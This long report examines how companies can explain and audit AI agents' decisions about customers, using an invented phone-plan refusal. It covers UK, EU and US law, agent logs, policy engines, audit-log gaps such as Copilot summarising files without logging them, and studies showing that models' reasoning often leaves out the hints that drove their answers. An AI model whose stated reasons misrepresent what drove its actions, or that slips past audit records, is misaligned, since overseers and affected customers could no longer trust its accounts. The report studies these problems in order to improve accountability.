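Draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK regulator, the ICO, helps to identify which steps of an agent's run are decisions, although it concerns UK law. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. A system that only applies a rule that a person has set does not make a decision. The ICO's example is a payment system that accepts some types of card and rejects others.

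The phone company might argue that its agent, too, only applies a rule. It could say that its policy bars plan changes after a late payment, so the person who wrote the policy made the decision. The rerun results count against this argument because the agent didn't do the same thing every time, as a system that only applied a rule would have.

| Step in the phone-plan run | Is it a decision about her? | Must the company explain it as one? |
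|---|---|---|
| The agent opens her account record | Not by itself | No, but she can ask when and why it did so |
| It opens her payment history | Not by itself | No, but she can ask when and why it did so |
| It declines her request | Yes, if it evaluates her record | If the effect on her is significant |
| It does not refer her to staff | Part of the refusal | Same as the refusal, which no person has then reviewed |

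Whether the refusal is significant is less certain. The ICO suggests looking at factors such as its effect on a person's finances, access to essential services and choices. A freeze on a bank account can be significant, while a film recommendation usually isn't. In CK's case, the Court of Justice did not discuss whether losing a €10 contract was serious enough, because the questions it received were based on the premise that Article 22 applied. A customer who keeps her phone service but pays more than she would like has a weaker claim than someone left without a phone, though the extra cost could matter a lot to someone short of money. If a company can't reliably tell which customers a decision will affect seriously, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

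Human involvement takes a decision out of these rules only if it is meaningful. The ICO expects the person to review the decision before it takes effect, understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. Occasional spot checks and designing the system don't count. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) adds that a company can easily look for human involvement in the wrong place if it misidentifies the decision.

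That mistake is easy to make with an agent because a run has many steps. The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises the ICO's position that several steps can together produce a significant effect, so a company must assess the whole workflow, and that a person's input at one point is not necessarily meaningful. For example, if an employee approved the agent's request to open the payment history, that would not make the refusal a human decision.

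### When the agent only reads a record

An agent that opens a customer's record without making a significant decision still processes her data, so the general right of access in Article 15 applies. In Pankki S (C-579/21), decided in June 2023, the Court of Justice considered how far this right goes. A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that other staff had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. In 2018 he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank would not name the employees, but said it had been checking for a conflict of interest because he might have been the person who owed money to a customer he advised.

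The Court held that he was entitled to know the dates and purposes of the consultations. He was not entitled to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account.

The phone company's customer could therefore ask when the agent opened her payment history and for what purpose, even if the agent then gave her the cheaper plan. The Court's reason for protecting employees' names does not apply to software, so the company would have little ground for hiding that an agent opened the record.

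A purpose is a justification for opening a customer's record, but the right of access does not clearly entitle the customer to know what caused the agent to open it.

The stated purpose also needs to be specific. In January 2026, the ICO warned that organisations might define an agent's purposes broadly enough to cover anything it could do, and said that each stage of processing should have its own specified purpose. A purpose such as "to handle your enquiry" would cover both the call records and the payment history. According to Legal 500, the ICO has since said that an agent's ability to spot a new use for personal data doesn't make that use compatible with the original purpose. A company can answer questions about purpose only if it keeps records of what the agent opened and why it was allowed to.

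### What UK law has required since February 2026

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now changed the part on automated decisions. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. UK law now generally allows significant automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, whereas EU law generally prohibits them, with listed exceptions.

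The law still sets tighter limits on sensitive data, such as information about health. The ICO points out that an agent may infer and use such data even when its purpose doesn't require it. If the customer's account contains a note that she paid late because she was in hospital, the agent's refusal might be based partly on health data. The company would then need her explicit consent or a specific legal ground.

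For other significant automated decisions, the company must give the customer information about the decision, let her give her side, arrange for a person to intervene if she asks, and let her contest the outcome. The Act does not say what the information must contain. It lets ministers add requirements by regulation and specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect.

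So far, the most detailed account of the duty is the ICO's draft guidance. The ICO's consultation (2026) on it ran from 31 March to 29 May. One part of the guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says that a company must provide information specific to the decision, and that repeating its privacy notice is not enough. The company must help the person understand what it decided, how it reached the decision and how the decision affects them. It should tell them which factors contributed and whether it used profiling or data from another organisation. A loan applicant, for example, might need to know what data the system processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

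By this standard, the company would need to tell the phone-plan customer that the agent looked at, say, the past six months and counted two late payments. It must also tell her how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it refuses her. If she challenges it, the company has one month to act, plus up to two more if the request is complex.

The ICO also advises that a human reviewer should see all the data the system used, consider anything the customer adds and be able to change the result. If reviewers often overturn the agent's decisions, the agent itself may be faulty. Overturned decisions are useful evidence for an auditor, though they cover only customers who complain.

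Older ICO guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with The Alan Turing Institute, is broader. *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and runs its system responsibly, from outcome-based ones, which explain a particular decision. It also identifies six types of explanation. The table's examples come from the phone-plan case.

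| Type | What it explains | Example for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Two late payments in the past six months |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system and who can review a decision | How to reach the complaints team |
| Data | What data the system used, and how | Her account record and payment history, but not her call records |
| Fairness | How the company avoids bias, and whether it treated her equitably | Refusal rates for customers with similar records |
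| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | How often reruns produce the same answer |
| Impact | What effects the system may have on people | What the refusal will cost her each month |

An organisation doesn't have to give everyone all six types of explanation. The rationale type would be the hardest to provide for an agent, because under the guidance an organisation should know how a model's components turn inputs into outputs and which features were most significant. That is realistic for a scoring model with a dozen inputs, but much less so for a language model that reads thousands of words of policy. Organisations should also ask whether the model they chose is interpretable enough for the effect it has on people. A phone company might therefore let the agent hold the conversation but use ordinary software with a fixed rule to decide on the plan.

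The UK has no settled guidance on AI agents yet. As Inside Privacy notes, the ICO's January 2026 report states that it is neither guidance nor a set of formal regulatory expectations. The report does say that splitting a task among several specialised agents may make the system more accurate, but can make a run harder to explain because it is harder to tell what data the system is using and where it makes decisions.

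Legal 500 reports that, in the October call for evidence, the ICO questioned whether a general explanation before a run begins is enough, because an agent's data sources can change each time. It suggested notices and approval steps during the run, even though they would slow it down. The ICO also expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

The call closed on 20 November 2026. Four days later, ICO director William Malcolm wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026) that guidance based on the responses would follow in spring 2027. The ICO is also preparing a formal code of practice on AI and automated decisions, as Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) describes.

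### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems to make a decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the "main elements" of the decision.

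This right does not require the decision to be solely automated. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a company might still owe an explanation when an employee makes the final decision. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Because the Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR as including a right to an explanation, Article 86 probably matters most for decisions in which a person took a meaningful part.

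The phone company's agent may not be a high-risk system. That category includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The system that scored CK would fit. An agent that checks for late payments before changing a plan might fit too, but the company could argue that it was applying a condition of the plan, not assessing whether the customer could pay.

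It is also unclear when this right starts to apply. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law adopted that July, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading the right already applies.

Two other provisions weaken that reading. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of systems that were in service before the postponed date, unless the design later changes significantly. A company that already runs such an agent therefore has a good argument that a customer can't rely on Article 86 yet. Replacing the agent's model after December 2027 might count as a significant change and end the exemption.

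### Credit law and California's rules in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. This applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that she had lived there for too short a time.

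In the Fair Credit Reporting Act, "key factors" are the reasons that lowered a person's credit score, listed in order of importance. A company that refuses someone because of a credit report generally has to disclose the score it used, along with the key factors, normally no more than four. A factor can lower a score considerably even when the lender would have refused the applicant without it, so the listed factors are not necessarily key factors in the sense used in this report.

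Neither law clearly covers the phone-plan refusal. The agent looked only at the company's own payment records, which are not a credit report. A request to change to a cheaper plan may not be an application for credit, although a request to buy a handset in instalments would be closer to one.

The rules on automated decision-making technology that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 are closer to the GDPR. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. An ordinary change of phone plan is not on that list, but instalment payment plans count as financial services.

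For covered decisions, a consumer in California can ask why the business used the technology, how the technology processed her personal information to produce an output about her, and how the business used that output in its decision. The business must answer, but it may withhold trade secrets. The distinction between the output and its use would be useful for an agent that advises staff, because the final decision may differ from the agent's advice.

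### Does any of these laws require the alternatives?

The EU and US rules require companies to give reasons, factors or a description of the procedure, but they don't mention the other actions a system could have taken. The Court of Justice's suggestion about changing the data comes close. Under it, a company would tell the customer what the agent would have done with a different record, but not what else it could have done with hers.

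California requires a business to tell consumers, before it uses the technology for a significant decision, what alternative process it will use for those who opt out. "Alternative" here means another way of making the decision rather than another decision the system could have made.

The ICO's draft guidance on safeguards comes closest. It recommends a system that can provide an audit trail of the key decision points and the factors considered at each. It adds: "If your system considered any alternatives, you should understand why these were not preferred." The ICO says these details help people understand and challenge a decision. But it uses "should" here, not the "must" it uses for duties in the Act, and it asks the company to understand why the alternatives were not preferred, not to list them for the customer.

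The condition "if your system considered any alternatives" is also hard to apply to a language model. A conventional system might score three offers and choose the highest, so its records show which offers it considered and why it rejected the other two. For an agent, the alternatives it says it considered, the ones it was likely to choose and the ones available to it can all differ, and the ICO doesn't say which it means.

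One can reasonably argue that the GDPR already requires companies to disclose some alternatives. The Court of Justice held that the explanation must enable a person to contest the decision effectively. The phone-plan customer could contest her refusal more easily if she knew that the agent could have referred her and that a company rule discouraged it. That rule is arguably among the "principles actually applied". But the Court did not clearly settle the point, because it was considering a credit score, where the result was a number and the question of other actions did not arise.

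The right to human intervention partly makes up for this. If the refusal is significant and solely automated, the customer can ask for a person to review it, even if she doesn't know that the agent could have passed her request to a person. If the refusal falls below that threshold, she may get only the dates and purposes of the agent's access to her records, with no explanation of the refusal and no right to a review.

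## What can logs and access rules show?

A company can tell a customer when its agent opened her payment history only if software recorded the event in a log at the time. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and describes the logs as partly structured. The software around the model supplies the structure, such as times, tool names and which step belongs to which run. The contents, such as the customer's message, are ordinary text.

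### What a log must hold

To explain a decision months later, someone has to reconstruct what text the model had and what it could have done, as well as what it did. For that, the log needs:

- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature;
- the instructions in force, word for word, including any summary that had replaced earlier conversation;
- the tools on offer, with their names, descriptions and order;
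- the permissions that applied at each call;
- the arguments of each call, which are the details the model filled in, such as a customer number and a period;
- the result of each call, exactly as the model received it;
- any approval or exception, and who gave it;
- the outcome, meaning the reply and any change in the company's systems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. It also recommends logging the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Those two are much harder to log. Software can copy a tool call as it passes, but it can't observe how information influenced a decision.

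Approvals are easy to overlook because they often happen outside the agent's software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) counts approvals and waivers as part of the record, along with technical events. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

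Wang and colleagues find that most logging methods record inputs, results and timings, while fewer record permissions or reasoning. Without a record of permissions, nobody can tell which alternatives were available, because a tool on the list may have been blocked for that customer.

### The log of the phone-plan run

A log for the phone-plan example might look like this. The details are invented, and a real log would hold the full text of each item.

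| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Run starts | Model version of 14 May; temperature 1; instructions version 14; five tools, with permission to use all of them on this customer's account |
| 10:02:11 | Customer's message | Asks for a cheaper plan |
| 10:02:14 | Tool call | Read account, customer 48213 |
| 10:02:15 | Result | Current plan, monthly price, contract date |
| 10:02:18 | Tool call | Read payment history, customer 48213, last six months |
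| 10:02:19 | Result | Six payments; March's arrived nine days late and April's twelve |
| 10:02:23 | Reply | Declines the request |
| 10:02:23 | Run ends | No approval requested; plan unchanged |

It answers some of the questions that the customer, the employee and the auditor might ask:

| Question | Does the log answer it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | Yes: her account and six months of payments, but not her call records |
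| When did it read them? | Yes, to the second |
| What information did it have when it declined? | Yes, if the log keeps the full text |
| Which alternatives were available? | Yes: changing the plan, referring her to staff, or reading her call records first |
| Did a person approve the refusal? | Yes: nobody did |
| Which alternatives were probable? | No, because this is a single run |
| Why did it open the payment history? | No |
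| Why did it decline rather than refer her? | No |

A log can also disprove an explanation. If someone told the customer that the agent had refused because of her heavy phone use, the log would show that the agent never opened her call records.

The log shows that the agent learned of two late payments and declined four seconds later. The late payments were therefore in the context and could have affected the reply, but the log doesn't show whether they did. It would look the same if the wording of a tool description had caused the refusal. Reruns can test the cause, and a good log makes them possible by preserving the context to start from.

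### Records in which the agent gives its own reasons

One response is to have the agent write down its reasons as it works. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a format for this, the Agent Execution Record, and illustrates it with an agent that investigates a database failure.

Vispute and Kadam distinguish an agent's computational state after a step from the reasoning behind that step. The state consists of the message history, the internal values of the agent's software, and the tool calls with their results. The reasoning consists of the agent's intent, what it concluded from the result, how that conclusion changed its strategy, and the plan it was following. They argue that the reasoning can't in general be recovered from the state in a consistent form. For example, two agents may make the same call to check a network service and get the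 same result, one because it is working through a list and the other because it noticed a clue in an error message.

An Agent Execution Record consists of five files:

1. The envelope identifies the agent, the model and prompt versions, the event that triggered the run, and the authority and permissions the agent had. It also lists the documents that entered the context, as opposed to those the agent could have looked up.
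2. The plans file holds each version of the plan, with a reason for every revision and a pointer to the step that prompted it.
3. The steps file gives an intent, an observation and an inference for each step, alongside the tool calls.
4. The verdict file holds the conclusion, a confidence score, the steps that support it, and the rejected alternatives with reasons.
5. The metadata file covers matters such as duration and cost.

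For the step in which the agent opened the payment history, the phone company's record might list the intent as "check whether the customer qualifies", the observation as "two late payments" and the inference as "not eligible, so decline". This seems to fill the gaps in the second table above. An auditor could also search thousands of such records, for example to find every run in which the agent opened a payment history without listing an eligibility check as its intent.

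However, Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent fills in the reasoning fields itself, so its account may be coherent but not match how it reached the decision. Entries may also sound plausible but have no content, and different models may describe the same reasoning in different styles. Vispute and Kadam reply that doctors' case notes are also self-reported and are still useful for audits.

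That comparison is fair within its limits, but their own argument about intent counts against the format. If the model's text contains no intent for a step, an intent field makes the model write a new one instead of recovering an earlier reason. The added text also becomes part of the context, so the record may change the behaviour it is meant to document. Vispute and Kadam themselves report that asking for structured reasoning often improves an agent's answers.

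To check the tool calls independently, three programs outside the agent's control record what it does. The first sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. The second logs every command the agent runs on the computer, and the third records every file it creates, changes or deletes. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them. After the run, another program compares them with the agent's own record to find calls the agent left out, calls it made up, and details that don't match. It then gives the record a fidelity score from 0 to 1.

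Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its request had gone to Ashburn. The check catches errors like this one, and in the phone-plan case it would catch a record that claimed the agent had read only the account. They accept that the check can't test the intent, the observation or the inference.

Their own example shows that a record can pass this check and still give an unsupported reason for rejecting an alternative. The agent first looks up the network addresses belonging to a database's name. In its verdict, it cites this step as the reason for ruling out a network failure, because "all nodes" were "reachable". But the lookup didn't test whether anything at those addresses responded. The tool call in the record could still match the intercepted one perfectly and earn full marks for fidelity. Because the format puts the reason next to the evidence,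 a reader who knows the tools can spot the problem, which is a real advantage. Vispute and Kadam have so far published a plan for evaluating the format, but no results.

### The FINOS control and the Minimal Explanation Packet

Financial firms have a more demanding checklist in FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of an AI governance framework from an open-source foundation for the finance industry. It asks firms to document why an agent selected particular tools, why it rejected the alternatives, and why it passed particular values to them. How much a firm should keep depends on what is at stake:

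| Tier | Intended for | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes uses with human oversight, where a data leak would be worse than a missing record | Basic security events and a written justification for keeping so little |
| 1 | Moderate stakes, and testing | Data, prompts, tool calls and outcomes, enough to reproduce a problem |
| 2 | Customer-facing decisions and regulated activities | The same, plus reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call, and alternatives where feasible |
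| 3 | High-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems | The same, plus full business context and protection against tampering |

The phone company's agent would belong in Tier 2. FINOS describes Tier 1 as enough to establish what happened without requiring an explanation of why, which is also true of an ordinary log. Tier 2 is meant to add the explanation, but the model writes it. FINOS warns that some model providers hide part of the reasoning, so firms using their models can't fully reach Tier 3. It also lists cost, data volume and privacy as challenges, but not the possibility that visible reasoning misstates why the agent acted. A firm could therefore satisfy the control with complete records that give the wrong reasons for the agent's actions.

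One benefit of writing the reasons before the call is that the agent can't adapt them to what it later finds. If it wrote "check eligibility" before it opened the payment history, it can't have based that reason on the two late payments.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, propose a smaller bundle for each decision, which they call the Minimal Explanation Packet. It has six parts:

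1. A short summary of the plan, with the main decision points and rejected alternatives.
2. References to the evidence the agent retrieved.
3. The inputs, outputs and errors of its tools.
4. Any policy rule that was triggered and any disparity between groups of people.
5. Digital signatures and times.
6. An estimate of the energy and computing power used.

Software also checks the packet before releasing a decision. The packet must have valid signatures and contents that match the log, the agent's actions must agree with its plan to at least a level τ, and the gap in treatment between groups must be at most ε. If any check fails, the software alerts a person and reverses the action. This could hold back the phone-plan refusal until an employee had seen it, but it could not undo the agent's reading of a payment history.

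None of these conditions tests whether a stated reason is true. A signature proves who signed the packet and that nobody has changed it since. Comparing the plan with the actions is more informative, because it would expose an agent that planned to check only the account but also opened the payment history. But an agent that planned to "check payments, then decide" and did so would pass regardless of why it declined. In Raza and colleagues' sample packet, the list of rejected options contains the name of one search tool but no reason for rejecting it. They do not specify values for τ and ε and have not tested the packet in a working system.

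### Explaining access by links in the data

Hospitals faced a similar problem before language models. Their systems logged every time an employee opened a patient's record, but usually not why. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) observed that the reason is often already in the hospital's database, so it can be found without asking the employee. For example, if Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, that explains why he looked at her record.

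They define an explanation as a path through the database that starts at the patient whose record someone opened and ends at the person who opened it. For Alice, the path is:

patient in the log → patient in the appointment → doctor in the appointment → user in the log

The path has to lead to the particular user who opened the record. "Alice had an appointment with someone else" doesn't explain why Dr. Dave opened her record. One general template, such as "the patient had an appointment with this user", can explain thousands of accesses. Software can find common templates for an administrator to approve.

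Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which 12,000 users accessed the records of 124,000 patients about 4.5 million times. Four simple templates explained 90% of accesses. They covered appointments, visits and documents involving the user, and repeat accesses by the same user to the same record.

That figure overstates how well the method works, because repeat accesses made up most of the log. Having opened a record before is a poor explanation for opening it again if nobody knows the reason for the first access. For first accesses, the other three templates together explained only about 11%, although 75% of those accesses concerned patients with some appointment, visit or document on file. The database typically listed the doctor in charge, but not the nurses and other staff who worked with that doctor.

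To fill this gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the log to work out who worked together. For any two employees u and v, their measure of connection amounts to

W(u, v) = Σ 1/nₚ²

where the sum runs over the patients whose records both opened, and nₚ is the number of employees who opened patient p's record. Sharing a patient whom few others see therefore counts for more. An algorithm then sorted staff into groups, and a new template explained an access if the patient had an appointment with someone in the user's group. With groups learned from the first six days, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh, again including repeats.

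Broad groups can make almost any access look justified. When the researchers put all employees into a single group, they could explain 81% of the first accesses on the seventh day, but the explanations meant little. To measure this effect, they mixed in an equal number of fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. At the level of grouping they preferred, more than 90% of the explained first accesses were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology data, that share fell to 66%.

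Random pairs are also easier to catch than real misuse. A nurse who misuses her access to look up a neighbour who is a patient on her own ward still has a valid path to the record. A path can show that a legitimate reason existed, but not that the person opened the record for that reason.

The method still lets auditors set most of the log aside and look at the accesses with no explanation. Fabbri and LeFevre (2012) extended it with patients' diagnoses in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*. Internet2's project summary, *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), stated that the system could filter out 95–99% of accesses, but this was a sales claim for a new company's product.

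A phone company would have to adapt the path. Its agent serves every customer, so a link from the customer to the agent exists in every chat and can't explain why the agent opened a particular record, much like a single group for the whole hospital. The path should run from the type of record to the customer's request. A request for a cheaper plan would explain opening the payment history if the policy on plan changes lists payment record as a condition. No such path would connect that request to the customer's call records, so an auditor could start with the runs in which the agent opened them anyway.

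### When a rule outside the model decides

Fabbri and LeFevre also considered explaining an access by naming the rule that permitted it. They rejected this for hospitals because staff change departments too often for anyone to maintain detailed rules, and a rule that is too strict could endanger a patient. Hospitals therefore let many more people open a record than have a reason to, so knowing that an employee had permission does little to explain why she opened it.

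An agent's permissions can be much narrower. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint between the agent and every tool. The agent proposes a call, and a separate program, the policy engine, checks it against the company's rules. The engine can allow the call, deny it or send it to a person for review, and the system logs each decision. The decision can depend on what the action would do, how much money is involved, and whether the instruction came from the customer or from a document the agent had read.

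Suppose the phone company has a rule that allows access to payment history if the customer is logged in and has asked for a plan change. When the agent proposes a call to retrieve that history, the engine checks both conditions, allows the call and logs the rule. The rule is a faithful reason for allowing the call because the engine applied it to reach the decision. We can also tell from the rule, without rerunning a model, that the engine would always have denied the call if the customer had not been logged in.

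The rule doesn't explain why the agent proposed the call. The engine would have allowed it even if the agent had picked the payment history only because it came first in the list of tools.

The engine's refusals can be just as clear. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a system in which agents submit proposed changes to a controlling component. When the component rejects a change, it logs the exact condition that the change would have violated. If the phone company's engine blocked a plan change because of a late payment, the logged condition would completely explain the block.

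In the phone-plan run, though, the agent wrote a refusal without ever proposing a plan change, so the engine had nothing to check and no rule to log. To get a reliable reason, the company would have to make the agent submit every request for a cheaper plan to the engine and give the customer the engine's decision. The late payments would then, by design, be the reason for the refusal.

A rule is also only as reliable as the facts it receives, and purpose is especially hard to establish. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that where the surrounding software can't supply the purpose of a call, the decision may rest on information from the model that the rule is supposed to control. If the agent labels its own request "plan change", the engine will apply its rule to that label even if the label is wrong.

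*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (2025) tests a system that automatically denies requests with no stated purpose. This may stop a careless employee, but a language model can easily produce a purpose for any request. It would be safer to take the purpose from the menu option that the customer chose before the chat began. In the paper's system, a language model also weighs requests that pass the fixed rules and writes a short rationale. When a fixed rule forces a denial, that rule is the reason. The rationale for any other decision is a self-explanation, and needs to be tested in the same way as an explanation from the agent.

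Where the company puts the checkpoint affects how much it can explain. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* compares six positions and finds a recurring trade-off. A checkpoint close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent's software may be able to bypass it. A checkpoint close to the database is harder to bypass but may be able to identify only the account that made the request. A rule that checks each call separately can also miss a harmful sequence, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, if each step is allowed on its own. The survey therefore recommends several checkpoints, and an explanation may have to combine their logs.

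### Missing entries

All of this assumes that the log is complete. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files, sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this could happen by chance, or a user could cause it by wording a request in a certain way. Another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier.

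Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. Microsoft classed it as important and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but told him it did not plan to notify customers. An independent test in Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) found that the records again listed the files Copilot had used. The fix didn't restore the entries that were already missing, and companies that relied on the earlier logs couldn't tell from them which entries were missing.

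A gap like this can lead a company to give a customer a false answer in good faith. A phone company that finds no log entry for her call records will tell her that the agent didn't open them. Unless the company has checked that the log is complete, it would be more accurate to say that the log contains no record of such access.

Logs can also omit changes to the agent itself. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log certain administrative changes for at least four weeks in August and September 2025, including changes to how agents were shared and how users signed in. Microsoft fixed the problem by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four affected event types were still not appearing consistently. An engineer who wants to know why an agent began opening payment histories last month needs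 this kind of entry.

Protecting a log against tampering doesn't reveal events that were never recorded. A common method gives each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code, so altering or deleting an entry later breaks the chain. An event that never entered the log leaves the chain intact, so to find it, the company has to compare the log with a second record from another source, such as the database's own list of queries. Wang and colleagues find that few logging methods combine records from inside the agent's software with observations from outside it.

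### Changed versions

A complete log can still refer to things that no longer exist. An entry that reads "Instructions version 14" is useful only if someone kept version 14. The same applies to tool descriptions, which may also stop matching what the tools do. If the phone company updates its payment tool to return twelve months of data but leaves "last six months" in the description, an auditor who relies on the description will misjudge what the agent saw. The log should therefore include the data the tool returned and the version of the tool's code.

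The model is harder to preserve, because it usually belongs to another company. If the provider has withdrawn the version that refused the customer, nobody can rerun the decision with it. Vispute and Kadam suggest replaying old cases with a new model, using the recorded tool results instead of live data. This is a good way to check whether an upgrade would change decisions. But if the new model also declines the customer's request, that doesn't show why the old one did. A company that expects complaints should run its tests while the original version is still available.

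### Full logs and little personal data

The best log for explaining a decision contains everything the model read. In the phone-plan case, that includes the customer's payment history, and each run adds another copy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a complete log can hold personal data, the agent's reasoning and access details in one place, which makes it attractive to attackers. Lawyers may also want the log. Office 365 IT Pros notes that if records show Copilot opening a file, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file.

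Data minimisation also conflicts with the AI Act, which will require some companies to keep logs. Once the postponed rules apply, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 12*. Organisations using these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. The full wording, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes an exception where other law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law, so it doesn't settle how much of a customer's payment history belongs in the log. An international standard on AI logging may eventually help, but Smith (2026) noted in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it was still a final draft.

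Companies can reduce the conflict by encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can read the log and deleting its contents on a schedule, but each measure has a drawback. If the company removes the payment dates, nobody can later test whether they led to the refusal. It could store a reference to the payment record instead of a copy. But if the bank's error is later corrected, the reference will lead to a record with no late payment and the refusal will look inexplicable, so the reference has to point to the record as it was on the day of the refusal.

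Different parts of the log can also be kept for different lengths of time. The phone company could delete the full text once the time for complaints has passed, but keep a short entry for longer, showing the time of access, the type of record and the rule that allowed it. Customers sometimes ask late, as the man in the Finnish bank case did after more than four years. A short entry would have been enough to give him the dates and purposes, but if an agent had opened his record, nobody could by then have tested what made it do so.

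## Does the reasoning written before a tool call show why it was made?

Many agents write reasoning text before they act. This text may correctly explain the action, but several lines of research show that it can also leave out what drove the action, or justify an action that had another cause. In the phone-plan run, the agent might have written "She wants a cheaper plan, so check whether she qualifies" before it opened the payment history, and "Two late payments, so the policy rules this out" before it declined. An employee who found this text in the log would probably treat it as the explanation, whether or not it was correct.

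### The case for reasoning text

The agent writes its reasoning before it makes the tool call, so it can't have adapted the reasoning to what it found afterwards. The reasoning also enters the context, so the model computes its next output partly from that text.

The reasoning a model writes can greatly affect its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts a thought into a model's reasoning, such as a resolution to avoid mentioning Lincoln. DeepSeek-R1 gave the targeted answer 99.7% of the time without an inserted thought, 43.6% with a plausible one, and 26.4% with an extreme one.

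Another method is to put an error into one step of the reasoning and see whether the model becomes less sure of the right answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this with three small, older models in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their score is the drop in the margin by which a model favours the right answer, as a percentage of the original margin's size. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model both scored above 96, so they depended heavily on the reasoning. On a logic test, Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of questions correctly but scored −52.5, meaning that errors in its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer. Whether a model uses its reasoning therefore varies with the model and the task. Errors in the last 15–30% of the text had little effect, but the researchers also cut everything after each error, so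 they removed less text when the error came late.

There is also an argument that some reasoning has to appear in the text. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so when a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. If this is right, a company could expect to see the reasoning behind a hard decision, but not necessarily an easy one.

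### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with added text that suggested a particular answer. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, the models' answers shifted markedly towards the suggestion, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave hints to models trained to reason at length and, when an answer followed the hint, checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8%, probably because its hints were more explicit and its judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The model may also have changed. Because these rates depend heavily on the test, a company can't assume that a published rate applies to its own agent.

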